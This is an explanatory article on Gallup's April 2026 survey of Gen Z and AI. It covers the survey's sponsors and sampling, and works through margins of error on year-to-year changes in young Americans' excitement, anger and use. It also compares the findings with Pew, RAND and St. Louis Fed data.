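# The April 2026 Gallup Survey of Gen Z and AI: Rising Anger, Falling Excitement and Flat Use

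## Who ran the survey, whom it asked and how to read a change from one year to the next

*The AI Paradox* is a report on how young Americans use generative artificial intelligence (AI) and how they feel about it. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or other content on request. Gallup, an American polling and consulting company, published the report on April 9, 2026 with the Walton Family Foundation, a charity, and GSV Ventures, an investment firm. It is based on a survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 who belong to Gen Z, the generation of Americans born from 1997 to 2012.

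The same partners had asked the same generation many of these questions in March 2025 and published the answers that April in Gallup's *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the 2026 results therefore include the change from 2025.

| Result | Who answered | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI daily or weekly | All Gen Z | 47% | 51% | +4 |
| AI makes me excited | All Gen Z | 36% | 22% | −14 |
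| AI makes me hopeful | All Gen Z | 27% | 18% | −9 |
| AI makes me angry | All Gen Z | 22% | 31% | +9 |
| AI makes me anxious | All Gen Z | 41% | 42% | +1 |
| AI tools can help me work faster | All Gen Z | 66% | 56% | −10 |
| AI tools can help me learn faster | All Gen Z | 53% | 46% | −7 |
| Risks of AI at work outweigh the benefits | Workers | 37% (first published as 36%) | 48% | +11 |
| Will need AI skills for study after high school | K-12 students | 47% | 52% | +5 |
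| My school has rules on AI | K-12 students | 51% | 74% | +23 |

Changes are in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. K-12 students are respondents still in primary or secondary school, mostly aged 14 to 18. To measure feelings, Gallup offered a five-step scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" and counted everyone who chose either "agree" answer. The 31% who are angry therefore include people who feel only mild irritation as well as those who feel it strongly.

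### The three partners and their interests

Gallup ran the survey and holds the copyright in the report. It sells research and advice to organisations, and the report ends with recommendations to employers and educators. Gallup's method statement omits who paid for the survey and who wrote the questions.

Descendants of Sam and Helen Walton, the family behind the retailer Walmart, lead the Walton Family Foundation, which has education as one of its three areas of work. According to Gallup's *Walton Family Foundation Gen Z Research* (2026), Gallup and the foundation have surveyed Gen Z together since 2023 in a series called Voices of Gen Z, which includes both AI surveys. Gallup lists more than two dozen joint reports, on subjects from rural youth to teachers' parental leave, including one on the working time teachers can save with AI.

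The foundation also pays for AI in classrooms. In May 2026 the Walton Family Foundation (2026) announced more than $220 million in active grants for reading and mathematics, some of which fund AI. One grantee is developing low-cost tools that diagnose reading difficulties, and another will supply 4,000 mathematics teachers with coaching and AI-enabled tools. The foundation is one of six funders of a $26 million programme, announced by the education nonprofit Digital Promise (2026), that builds public datasets and tests for classroom AI. It also supports Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Education*, a programme whose organisers say AI has "massive potential" to improve learning.

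GSV Ventures, a venture capital firm that buys shares in young companies, has the most direct financial stake. ASU+GSV Summit's *GSV Impact*, a page on the firm's own site, gives a portfolio of 82 companies and includes AI for teaching and learning among its investment themes. A staff profile on the same site, ASU+GSV Summit's *Claire Zau*, names the online course provider Coursera, the classroom app ClassDojo and the student job site Handshake among the firm's investments. According to Entrepreneur India's *SigIQ.ai Raises USD 9.5 Mn Funding*, GSV Ventures also co-led the first large funding round of SigIQ.ai, which makes AI tutors. EdTechReview lists the firm among the investors in MagicSchool.ai, which sells teachers AI tools for planning lessons and writing tests. Companies like these could lose customers if young people turned against AI.

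GSV is also a founder of the ASU+GSV Summit (ASU is Arizona State University), a yearly conference for education companies, investors and school leaders that draws more than 7,000 people. The partners timed both surveys to it. They presented the 2025 results on the day of publication, at ASU+GSV Summit's *Gen Z on AI* (2025), and the 2026 results at two sessions on April 14, five days after publication. One of these, ASU+GSV Summit's *Exposure≠Trust* (2026), was part of the sponsored programming, and its organisers asked how to "help Gen Z get more comfortable" with AI.

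All of this gives the sponsors reasons to want more AI in education. The main results are unfavorable to AI, so there is little sign that the sponsors' interests biased the figures in its favor. Their outlook is easier to see in the advice. Gallup recommends "structured, purposeful AI engagement" to build young people's competence and confidence, but does not recommend using AI less. A reader can accept the figures without agreeing that low enthusiasm is a problem schools and employers should fix.

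### Whom Gallup asked

Gallup found its respondents through the Gallup Panel, a standing group of about 100,000 adults who have agreed to answer surveys. Gallup started the panel in 2004 and recruits members by dialling random telephone numbers and contacting random addresses. Nobody can join without an invitation. Pollsters call this a probability-based panel because they know the chance that any household had of being selected, so they can project the answers to the whole population.

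Many online polls instead use opt-in panels, whose operators recruit through advertisements or customer lists and often let people sign themselves up. Gallup points out that nobody knows a person's chance of ending up in such a panel. Pollsters therefore cannot calculate a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample, according to ABC News' *Sampling Error*.

Gallup invites people to its panel at random, but those who take part are not a random sample of those invited. Gallup (2022) reported that about 10% of invited people join and about 40% of members answer a typical one-week survey, so roughly four in every hundred people invited end up in a given survey. The share is probably lower for Gen Z, because members under 30 drop out of the panel more often than average.

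Gallup corrects for uneven participation by weighting. If a group makes up 10% of the population but only 5% of the sample, each answer from that group counts double. The method statement for the 2026 survey doesn't list the traits Gallup weighted on, but Gallup (2026) published a list in August for the next survey in the series, which had the same design. For that survey, Gallup matched the sample to national figures for gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region, but not for attitudes to technology. If people who dislike computers are less willing to join a panel and fill in web forms, both surveys would understate hostility to AI. If that bias stays about the same size, it distorts the level in each year more than the change between years.

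Gallup stopped keeping children in the panel around 2012, so it reached teenagers only through adult members who had reported a child aged 18 or younger at home. In 2026, it surveyed 695 people aged 14 to 18 this way. The other 877 respondents, aged 18 to 29, were panel members themselves.

| | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Web interviews | March 6–13, 2025 | February 24–March 4, 2026 |
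| Ages | 13 to 28 | 14 to 29 |
| All respondents | 3,465 (±2.4 points) | 1,572 (±3.6 points) |
| Panel members aged 18 and over | 2,005 | 877 |
| Teenagers contacted through parents | 1,460 | 695 |
| Still in K-12 school | 1,460 (±3.3 points) | 656 (±5.4 points) |
| No longer in K-12 school | 2,005 (±3.3 points) | 916 (±4.6 points) |

The two surveys used similar methods and ran at a similar time of year, but the 2026 sample is less than half as large, so its results are less precise. Gallup also divided the respondents slightly differently. In 2025, the number of teenagers contacted through their parents was the same as the number still in school. In 2026, the two numbers differed by 39, presumably because 39 of the teenagers had already left school and Gallup counted them with the older group.

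### Telling a real change from chance

The figures in brackets are margins of sampling error, which show how much a sample's result is likely to differ from the population's by chance. If Gallup repeated the 2026 survey 100 times with fresh samples, about 95 of the results would fall within 3.6 points of the true figure. A result of 31% for anger therefore suggests a true share between about 27% and 35%.

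Weighting widens the margin of error, because chance affects a result more when a few answers count double or triple than when every answer counts once. AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, warns in *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) that these "design effects" can be substantial, and they are in this survey. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin on a result near 50% is about 98/√*n* points, or 2.5 points for 1,572 people. Gallup's published margin, which includes the design effects, is 3.6 points. A simple random sample of about 740 people, roughly half as many as Gallup surveyed, would have the same margin.

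A comparison of two years involves luck twice, since either sample may have missed in either direction. The margin for the difference is therefore larger than the margin for either year. It is smaller than the two added together, because two independent errors will often partly cancel. The usual rule is to square the two margins, add them and take the square root:

√(3.6² + 2.4²) = √(12.96 + 5.76) = √18.72 ≈ 4.3 points

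Anger rose by nine points, about twice this margin, so chance is a very poor explanation. The true increase is probably between about five and 13 points. Weekly use rose by four points, just under the margin, so the true change could be anything from a very slight fall to a rise of about eight points.

Given that second range, the surveys cannot establish whether weekly use grew or stood still, so the data fit two different descriptions of the four-point change. *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* (2026), Gallup's own article on the results, calls use "essentially unchanged". *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026), a Walton Family Foundation press release, describes the change as slow growth.

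The rule is approximate and slightly too strict for results far from 50%, where sampling error is smaller. For anger, the fuller calculation gives a margin of 3.9 points instead of 4.3. *MOE*, a public calculator from the polling firm Langer Research Associates, handles such comparisons and allows for weighting.

For K-12 students both samples are smaller, so a change has to be larger before it means much:

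√(5.4² + 3.3²) = √(29.16 + 10.89) = √40.05 ≈ 6.3 points

The share of students who report school rules on AI rose by 23 points, and the share who expect to know how to use AI in daily life when they leave high school rose by 12. Both changes are larger than this margin, the first far larger. The share who think they will need AI skills for further study rose by only five points. Under this rule, that change could be due to chance, though Gallup lists it among its key findings as an increase.

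For people who have left school, the margin of error on a year-to-year change is about 5.7 points. Gallup publishes no separate margin for those with jobs, but it must be wider because there are fewer of them. If only half of the people who have left school were working, the margin for workers would be about eight points, still smaller than the 11-point rise in the share of workers who see more risk than benefit in AI. The share of workers who put most trust in work done without AI rose from 64% to 69%, which is within the margin, and Gallup itself describes the result as similar to the year before. The organisers of the sponsored session in April nonetheless told their audience that trust in AI-assisted work had declined.

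At the 95% confidence level, about one comparison in 20 will exceed its margin of error by chance when nothing has changed, and Gallup reports around 20 comparisons with 2025. A change that barely exceeds its margin may therefore be due to chance. The falls in excitement and hope and the rise in anger are at least twice their margins, and chance alone rarely produces differences that large.

### What two surveys a year apart cannot show

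The second conference session, ASU+GSV Summit's *The AI Paradox* (2026), described the research as "longitudinal", a word researchers normally keep for studies that return to the same people. Gallup's published results come from a repeated cross-section, which puts the same questions to a new sample each time. In 2023, Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation launched a "Gen Z Panel" meant to track the generation over time (Gallup, 2023), but the method statement for the 2026 survey refers only to the general Gallup Panel, and the report has no results for people who answered in both years.

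The surveys therefore track the generation as a whole, not the same individuals over time. A nine-point rise in anger could mean that 9% of young people became angry and nobody stopped being angry, or that 20% became angry and 11% stopped. Groups within the sample change too. Some people will have started using AI daily between 2025 and 2026 and others will have stopped, so a shift in daily users' average opinion may partly reflect a change in who belongs to the group.

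The respondents also moved up a year in age. Gallup defines Gen Z by year of birth, so 13-year-olds left the sample and 29-year-olds entered it. This matters most for K-12 students. In 2025, 45% of middle school students reported that their school had AI rules, against 54% of high school students, and 41% of middle school students used AI weekly, against 53% of high school students. With fewer middle schoolers in the sample, the overall figures for rules and weekly use would both rise a little even if no school or student had changed. The effect is small. If the middle school share of the student sample fell by 20 points, the share reporting rules would rise by about two points, compared with the actual rise of 23 points.

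Gallup's 2025 and 2026 reports give different figures for two of the 2025 results. The share of workers who saw more risk than benefit in AI rose from 36% in the first report to 37% in the second, and the share of K-12 students who expected to need AI in their careers rose from 44% to 45%. Gallup does not explain either revision. The student figure combines "agree" and "strongly agree" answers, and Gallup notes that such sums can vary by a point depending on when it rounds them. This cannot explain the change in the worker figure, which is a single answer.

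Gallup's one-point restatement of the 2025 workplace result might reflect a change in who counted as a worker. Under the 2025 charts on AI at work, Gallup described the respondents as "Gen Z adults", although the text beside them refers to workers. Under the 2026 charts, it described them as "employed Gen Zers". If the first group included people without jobs, Gallup may have recalculated the 2025 result for the employed alone. The printed wording also differs, since Gallup asked about AI "in the workplace" in 2025 and offered answers about AI "in the workforce" in 2026. A person could think AI harmless in their own office and still fear for jobs across the country, so the second wording might draw more worried answers. The one-point restatement makes little difference to an 11-point rise, but the wording could make more, so the workplace result is somewhat less secure than the results on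 feelings.

Gallup added curiosity to the list of feelings in 2026, the only change to those questions, and 49% agreed that AI made them curious. The addition could have affected other answers, since someone who has just agreed to "curious" may feel less need to agree to "excited". But respondents rated each feeling separately, so the addition probably explains little of the 14-point fall in excitement.

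Finally, the comparison includes only one earlier year, 2025, so it cannot show whether excitement had been falling for some time or whether March 2025 was an unusual high point. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, advises readers of election polls to wait until other surveys replicate a dramatic result, and it puts more confidence in a series of polls than in one or two. Gallup's changes are larger than those that usually decide an election, but the same advice applies, because other pollsters should also find any real change in how Gen Z feels about AI.

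## How feelings about AI changed, and among whom

Excitement about AI fell by 14 points between the two years, the largest change among the opinions Gallup compared. Hope fell by nine points, anger rose by nine, and anxiety barely changed. Respondents rated each feeling as a way to complete the sentence "Artificial intelligence makes me ...".

Curiosity was the most common feeling in 2026, at 49%. Gallup added it to the survey that year, so there is no earlier figure to show whether young people have become more or less curious.

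Among the other four feelings, excitement came second only to anxiety in 2025. Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski, a lead author of *The AI Paradox*, told Education Week that good and bad feelings were "kind of balancing" that year (Walsh, 2026, *Frustration, Skepticism*). By 2026, anger had overtaken both excitement and hope.

The published figure for excitement can fall without anyone coming to dislike AI, because a respondent who moves from "agree" to "neither agree nor disagree" lowers it. The rise in anger is a separate change, and it happened in slightly different groups.

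### Mixed feelings

Respondents could agree with any number of the four feelings. In 2025, Gallup found that 26% felt only positive emotions (excitement, hope or both) and 30% felt only negative ones (anxiety, anger or both). Another 17% felt both kinds, and 27% felt none of the four.

The 30% and the 17% add up to 47% of respondents who felt anxious, angry or both. Anxiety (41%) and anger (22%) total 63%, so about 16% must have felt both. Roughly three in four angry young people were therefore also anxious, though most anxious young people were not angry.

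Gallup did not publish the same breakdown for 2026. Anger rose by nine points while anxiety stayed level, so some people who were already anxious may have become angry too. But the totals would be the same if the newly angry had felt no anxiety in either year.

### Differences by age, sex and race

Gallup reported in its press release *Gen Z Is Using AI* (2025) that AI made 53% of Gen Z adults anxious but only 21% of those still at school. Anxiety was more common than excitement among adults, women, and White and multiracial respondents, while excitement was more common among school pupils, men, and Asian and Black respondents. Gallup noted that the more anxious groups also used AI less.

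Gallup's report breaks down feelings in 2026 only by how often people use AI, but the age gap seems to have lasted. The Up and Up's *ai anxiety core*, an issue of a newsletter about Gen Z published on the day of the survey, reported that 14- to 21-year-olds were less anxious than those aged 22 and over. According to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), Hrynowski said the oldest were the angriest.

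### Daily users, occasional users and non-users

In 2026, 22% of respondents used AI every day and 19% never used it. The rest were occasional users, who used it weekly, monthly or once every few months. Gallup reports how daily users and non-users felt about AI. The figures below for occasional users are estimates, made by subtracting the other two groups from the overall results.

| AI makes me ... (2026) | All Gen Z | Daily users | Occasional users (estimate) | Non-users |
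|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 49% | 69% | 48% | 28% |
| Excited | 22% | 44% | 20% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 18% | 38% | 16% | 2% |
| Anxious | 42% | 28% | 41% | 60% |
| Angry | 31% | 18% | 27% | 59% |

The differences between daily users and non-users are far larger than any year-to-year change. Daily users were 11 times as likely as non-users to feel excited and less than a third as likely to feel angry. Axios noted that daily users were also more curious, excited and hopeful than weekly users.

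Nearly two in three young people who are angry about AI use it at least occasionally. Non-users are the most likely to be angry, but there are not many of them, so they account for only about 11 of the 31 percentage points. Occasional users account for about 16 and daily users for about four.

### Where the change came from

Among daily users, excitement fell by 18 points in a year and hope by 11. Gallup called their anger and anxiety "statistically similar" to the year before. The margin of error on a change in this small group is roughly nine points, so excitement clearly fell, but the fall in hope is less certain.

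Adding the 18 points back shows that about 62% of daily users were excited in 2025. Daily users were 19% of the sample that year, so they supplied 19% of 62, or about 11.8, of the 36 points of excitement in the whole generation. Everyone else supplied the remaining 24.2 points. Dividing by their share of the sample gives the rate of excitement among them, and the same steps work for 2026:

2025: (36 − 0.19 × 62) ÷ 0.81 ≈ 30%

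2026: (22 − 0.22 × 44) ÷ 0.78 ≈ 16%

Excitement among people who do not use AI every day therefore fell by nearly half. By the same method, hope in this group fell from about 22% to about 12%.

Gallup also published how many non-users were excited in 2025 (10%), so it is possible to divide "everyone else" into occasional users and non-users.

| Group | Share of Gen Z, 2025 → 2026 | Excited, 2025 → 2026 | Points supplied to the total, 2025 → 2026 |
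|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 19% → 22% | 62% → 44% | 11.8 → 9.7 |
| Occasional users | 60% → 59% | 37% → 20% | 22.1 → 11.6 |
| Non-users | 21% → 19% | 10% → 4% | 2.1 → 0.8 |
| All Gen Z | 100% | 36% → 22% | 36 → 22 |

Occasional users account for more than ten points of the 14-point fall in Gen Z's excitement about AI. Daily users account for about two, partly because there were slightly more of them in 2026. But excitement fell steeply at every level of use. It dropped by about as many points among occasional users as among daily users, and it mostly disappeared among non-users, few of whom had been excited before.

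These are estimates from rounded figures. Rounding could shift the 30% and the 16% by about a point each, and sampling error by more, but neither is nearly large enough to explain a 14-point fall.

Excitement about AI among daily users fell from 62% to 44%, and new daily users who were less keen on AI may explain some of the fall. Daily users grew from 19% to 22% of the generation. If everyone who used AI daily in 2025 had continued and none of the additional users were excited, the excited users, 11.8% of the generation, would still have made up about 54% of the group. New users could explain the whole fall only if many of the 2025 enthusiasts had also stopped using AI daily, which the two surveys cannot rule out.

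Anger is harder to divide up, because Gallup has not published the 2025 figure for daily users. If it was 18%, the same as in 2026, the calculation runs:

2025: (22 − 0.19 × 18) ÷ 0.81 ≈ 23%

2026: (31 − 0.22 × 18) ÷ 0.78 ≈ 35%

On that assumption, anger rose by about 12 points among people who don't use AI daily, which accounts for nearly all of the overall nine-point increase. With samples of this size, the survey could have missed a real rise of up to about seven points among daily users. Even then, daily users would account for only about two of the nine points, and anger among everyone else would still have risen from about 25% to 35%.

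The closing recommendations in Gallup's report describe negative sentiment as rising "even among frequent users", but its results show no measurable rise in anger or anxiety among daily users. Gallup may have had weekly users in mind, but it gives no yearly comparison for them. Its figures do show that daily users became less positive.

### Does use make people warmer, or do people who dislike AI avoid it?

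Daily users feel much better about AI than non-users, perhaps because using it shows them what it does well and eases some of their fear. Or people who dislike AI may avoid it, so that the daily users are mainly those who liked it from the start.

If using AI makes young people like it more, schools and employers should expect their feelings about it to improve with practice. But more practice may not help if young people use AI less because they already dislike it.

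Gallup calls frequency of use "the strongest predictor of positive sentiment" and links "familiarity" with favourable views. These are correlations, so one could equally say that positive feelings predict use, though Gallup's wording suggests that experience comes first. In its 2025 report, Gallup was more careful about a similar pattern and left open whether young people use AI more because they believe in its benefits or see the benefits because they use it.

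Researchers call it a treatment effect when using a technology changes people's attitudes, and a selection effect when attitudes determine who uses it. Both produce the same result in a survey that questions each person once. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) makes this point about its own analysis of use and attitudes in Pew Research Center data. Telling the two effects apart takes either an experiment or repeated interviews with the same people.

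Other surveys of students find the same link and have the same limitation. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) found that among computing students at several institutions, heavier users had more positive attitudes and were somewhat less sceptical and worried. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) used a computer program to score how positive students at an elite college sounded when they described what had influenced their use of AI. Between 69% and 85% of students with negative scores used AI for academic work, compared with 87% to 100% of those with positive scores. This is consistent with dislike keeping some students away from AI, though most of those with negative scores still used it. Because the question was about use, the scores may also partly reflect how much students used AI rather than how they had felt beforehand.

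A third factor could also influence both use and feeling, but age cannot explain much of the link between them. In 2025, anxiety was 26 points higher among non-users than among daily users, and 32 points higher among adults than among pupils. For age alone to produce the first gap, the share of adults would have to be about 80 points higher among non-users than among daily users. A difference that large is not possible, because 45% of adults used AI weekly, which is between the figures for middle school and high school pupils.

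Guidance from adults may also affect how students feel about AI. Hrynowski told Walsh that students use AI more, and feel less anxious and angry about it, when a teacher shows them a good way to learn with it. The teacher's help may cause both, or teachers who encourage AI may work in schools where students and parents already liked it.

### What experiments add

Experiments can separate the two explanations because researchers decide who uses AI. The available experiments mostly concern emotional support, a narrow part of what young people do with AI, and they did not focus on Gen Z.

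Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, divided 149 adults into two groups with a similar mix of gender, mental health and previous AI use. They asked 89 of them to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks about topics such as stress or personal struggles. The other 60 carried on as usual. Compared with the others, the daily users grew more attached to their chatbot, found it more empathetic and became more satisfied with it.

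Their general attitude towards AI did not measurably change. The estimated effect was an improvement of about two percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly four points. A study of this size could have missed a small effect, but it found nothing close to the gap between Gallup's daily users and non-users. People can come to like a particular product without thinking better of AI as a whole, which is what Gallup asked about.

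*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of this choice, for a five-minute conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference also appeared among people who had asked for a human.

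This is weaker evidence that use creates warmth than it may seem, because 70% of participants in one experiment and 63% in the other had already chosen the AI before the conversations. Talking to the AI barely changed overall demand for it, and most of the gap arose because talking to a human made people more willing to choose a human. Participants, including those who had not wanted the AI, rated it as more supportive after the conversation than they had expected, which is a clearer sign of warming.

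The same experiments also support the idea that people's existing feelings about AI affect how much they enjoy using it. People who had chosen the AI enjoyed the conversation more than people who had wanted a human but got the AI, although the AI's replies were about equally empathetic. If this holds outside emotional support, a reluctant student who has to use AI will enjoy it less than a willing one, and the initial difference in their feelings may persist.

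Experience with AI does not always improve opinions over longer periods either. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) resurveyed 114 participants from Chandra and colleagues' study in August 2025, a year after it ended. On average, they rated themselves as more dependent on AI than before, while their positive attitudes fell from 3.90 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. This is similar to what Gallup found among daily users, but this study followed the same individuals. Their negative attitudes also weakened, so these adults seem to have become less emotional about AI in general, whereas Gen Z as a whole became angrier.

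Neither explanation fits Gallup's trend well. If use were the main source of warmth, daily users should have kept their enthusiasm after another year of use, but they lost a good deal of it. If dislike kept people away, the share of non-users should have risen with anger, but it went from 21% to 19%. Dislike may still have held back growth in use, and some angry people may feel obliged to use AI for school or work. Both explanations may therefore help account for the gap between users and non-users at any one time, but the change between 2025 and 2026 more probably came from something other than how much young people used AI.

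### What "angry" leaves open

The statement "Artificial intelligence makes me angry" doesn't specify what about AI causes the anger. A respondent could agree because chatbots give bad answers, because of how AI companies behave, or because of what AI might do to the job market. Gallup's summary describes the results as feelings "about using AI", which is narrower than the question.

Interviews suggest that young people's anger has many different targets. A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told CBS News' *Why are more young people angry about AI?* (2026) that AI was great for research, but that companies were pushing it on consumers for profit. Julie Lee, a psychologist interviewed for the same report, said many of her young patients feel that others are forcing the technology on them and expecting them to cope. People with these complaints might not object to the tools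 themselves.

Readers of The Up and Up gave other reasons for disliking AI. A 19-year-old in New York said it was affecting their ability to get hired in ways older people did not understand. Another 19-year-old, in Pennsylvania, objected to the data, water and other resources that AI consumes. An 18-year-old in Ohio described being "mad at myself" for using it too much. The newsletter's readers are not a representative sample, and the Walton Family Foundation supports its author's work, so these answers show what kinds of anger exist but not how common each is.

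How anger affects people's use of AI depends on what they are angry about. Someone who objects to AI's water consumption may stop using it, while someone who worries about getting hired may use it every day to keep up with other applicants. The Ohio student is angry because of heavy use. Gallup did not ask why respondents were angry, so the 31% who reported anger include people who want better tools, stricter rules for companies, or nothing to do with AI.

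## Whether young people's use of AI has levelled off

Gen Z's use of AI changed much less than their feelings about it. When Gallup asked in 2026 how often they used AI in their daily life, 22% of Gen Z respondents said every day, 29% weekly, 11% monthly, 20% once every few months and 19% never.

| How often Gen Z uses AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 19% | 22% |
| Weekly | 28% | 29% |
| Monthly or every few months | 32% | 31% |
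| Never | 21% | 19% |

No category changed by more than three points. (The 2026 column adds up to 101% because of rounding.) The margin of error on the change in daily use is about 3.5 points, so the three-point rise could be due to chance. If the rise is real, about a sixth more young people used AI every day than a year earlier.

### Which young people use AI most

| Use AI at least weekly | 2025 | 2026 |
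|---|---|---|
| Asian | 65% | about 60% |
| Black | 52% | 57% |
| Hispanic | 45% | 52% |
| White | 42% | 47% |
| Male | 51% | 54% |
| Female | 44% | 50% |
| Adults who have left school | 45% | 48% |

Weekly use rose in every group here except Asian respondents. The same people appear in several rows, and most parts of a total have to rise when the total does, so these increases are not six separate signs of growth. The gap between Asian and White respondents narrowed from 23 points to about 13. Some of the narrowing is probably chance, since the Asian group is small and an unusually high result in one survey tends to be followed by one closer to the average.

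School pupils used AI more than adults did, with 56% using it at least weekly in 2026. Gallup gave no combined figure for pupils in 2025, only 53% for high school and 41% for middle school. If a third of the pupils were in middle school, the combined figure was about 49%:

(⅓ × 41) + (⅔ × 53) = 49%

On that assumption, weekly use among pupils rose by about seven points. Roughly two of those points would come from the 2026 sample having fewer middle school pupils, which leaves five. That is within the 6.3-point margin of error for pupils, so there may have been no growth, but growth of up to 11 points would fit the data equally well.

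Gallup also found that pupils whose parents often used AI were much more likely to use it daily or weekly, and that the children of non-users were much more likely to use it rarely or never. Parents may pass on the habit, but families also share incomes, devices and opinions about technology, and some teenagers will have introduced their parents to AI.

### The contrast with the workforce

Gallup contrasted Gen Z's flat use of AI with faster growth at work. It said that workers' access to AI rose by 50% in 2025, and that the share of work hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1% to 5.7% "in the same period". It concluded that adoption among younger people "is not growing on its own".

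The figures for work hours come from a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that three economists run with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, part of the US central bank. Gallup cites *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), which also found that the share of adults using AI had risen ten points in 12 months, to 54.6%. The dates do not match Gallup's well. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the same bank's FRED Blog, places the 4.1% in about the third quarter of 2024, some six months before the first Gallup survey.

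The two surveys also measure different things. Gallup counted people, while the 4.1% and 5.7% are shares of hours, which can grow because more people use AI or because each user relies on it more. The later figures make it possible to separate the two. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of workers who had used AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%, and the share of work hours rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, AI assisted this much of each user's working time:

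2024: 4.1 ÷ 28.2 ≈ 14.5%

2026: 6.3 ÷ 39.2 ≈ 16.1%

Most of the growth therefore came from new users, and only a little from heavier use by each one.

Weekly use of AI at work rose by 11 percentage points in 21 months, or about six points a year. Given Gallup's margin of error, weekly use among Gen Z could have risen by up to about eight points, so young people may have kept pace with the workforce.

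Gallup's contrast is better supported for the share of people who use AI at all. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), that share rose from 45% of adults in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026, nearly ten points a year. Among Gen Z it went from 79% to 81%, and even with a generous allowance for chance, the rise would be only five or six points. But Gen Z had much less room to grow, since it started at 79% rather than 45%.

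### Young adults and their elders

Pew's figures indicate who was catching up. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,119 American adults that Pew carried out from February 17 to 23, 2026, the week before Gallup's.

| Use AI chatbots | 2024 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 55% | 66% | +11 |
| Ages 30–49 | 41% | 61% | +20 |
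| Ages 50–64 | 25% | 42% | +17 |
| Ages 65 and over | 12% | 23% | +11 |

People in their 30s and 40s had almost caught up with the under-30s, and slightly more of them used chatbots daily (34% versus 31%). So a national average can rise quickly even when the youngest adults contribute little to the increase.

Pew's 11-point rise among under-30s covers about two years, and much of it may have happened before Gallup's first survey in March 2025. The real increase may also be larger than the table shows, because Pew asked in 2024 whether people had "ever used" a chatbot and in 2026 whether they use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and stopped could have answered yes to the first question and no to the second.

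Pew's comparison for ChatGPT alone covers a shorter period, and it supports Gallup's finding. Over the past year, use of ChatGPT rose in every age group except the youngest adults, 61% of whom now use it. Young adults may have taken up its competitors instead, since 30% of under-30s use Google's Gemini and 10% use Anthropic's Claude. Those who added Gemini to ChatGPT would not change the share of young adults who use AI, though they might be using it more.

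### Homework

The strongest evidence against a plateau comes from students. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, launched its American Youth Panel in 2024 with money from the Gates Foundation. According to RAND's *Preparing Students for What Comes Next* (2026), the panel has about 2,000 members aged 12 to 21 and recruits young people and their parents from a sample of addresses, which makes it probability-based like Gallup's.

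Using this panel, Schwartz and Diliberti (2026) found in *More Students Use AI for Homework* that the share of students from middle school to college who used AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December 2025. RAND's press release, published by eSchool News as *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow*, attributes the rise largely to middle and high school students and describes use among college students as "relatively steady".

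In middle schools the share rose from 30% to 46%. In high schools it rose from 49% to 63%, according to the trade publication K-12 Dive, though *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026) gives the December figure as 60%. By either figure, the high school share rose more than ten points in seven months.

The overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance. MeriTalk SLG's *AI Use for Homework Jumps, Schools Urged to Clarify Rules* gives the December sample as 1,214 people. If the May sample was about as large, and weighting reduced the precision of RAND's survey as much as Gallup's, the margin of error on the change would be just under six points. Ageing does not explain the rise either. Older students use AI more, but pupils in any given grade are a few months younger in December than in May.

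Other surveys also suggest that the use of AI for schoolwork has grown, although their questions changed over time. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on Pew's survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted from September 25 to October 9, 2025. In that survey, 64% of teenagers used chatbots, about three in ten used them daily, and 54% had used them for help with schoolwork. Only about half of the parents thought their teenager used chatbots, so surveys that rely on parents' answers would miss some use.

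The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) compares the 54% of teenagers who use any chatbot for schoolwork with an earlier Pew result, in which 26% had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024. Some of the apparent doubling must therefore come from students who used only other chatbots, such as Copilot or Gemini, which the earlier question left out.

College students were already heavy users of AI. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* reports that 57% used it for coursework at least weekly and about one in five daily. These figures come from a separate study with the Lumina Foundation, an education charity. The EDU Ledger's *Lumina Foundation-Gallup Survey Examines AI Use Among College Students* dates the study to autumn 2025 and gives a sample of nearly 3,800. Price (2026), in *Most College Students Use AI, Even as Institutions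 Lag on Clear Policies*, notes that only 13% of the students never used AI for coursework.

### Why the surveys give different results

RAND probably found a jump where Gallup found little change because RAND asked about homework and Gallup asked about daily life. Different dates cannot explain it, since RAND's increase falls entirely within the year between Gallup's two surveys. In March 2025, more than three-quarters of each age group in Gallup's survey had already used AI, while in May fewer than half of RAND's students used it for homework, which left many young people who used AI for other purposes. A girl who chatted with a bot for fun every week in the spring and began asking it about her algebra homework in the autumn would count as a new user in RAND's figures but as the same weekly user in Gallup's.

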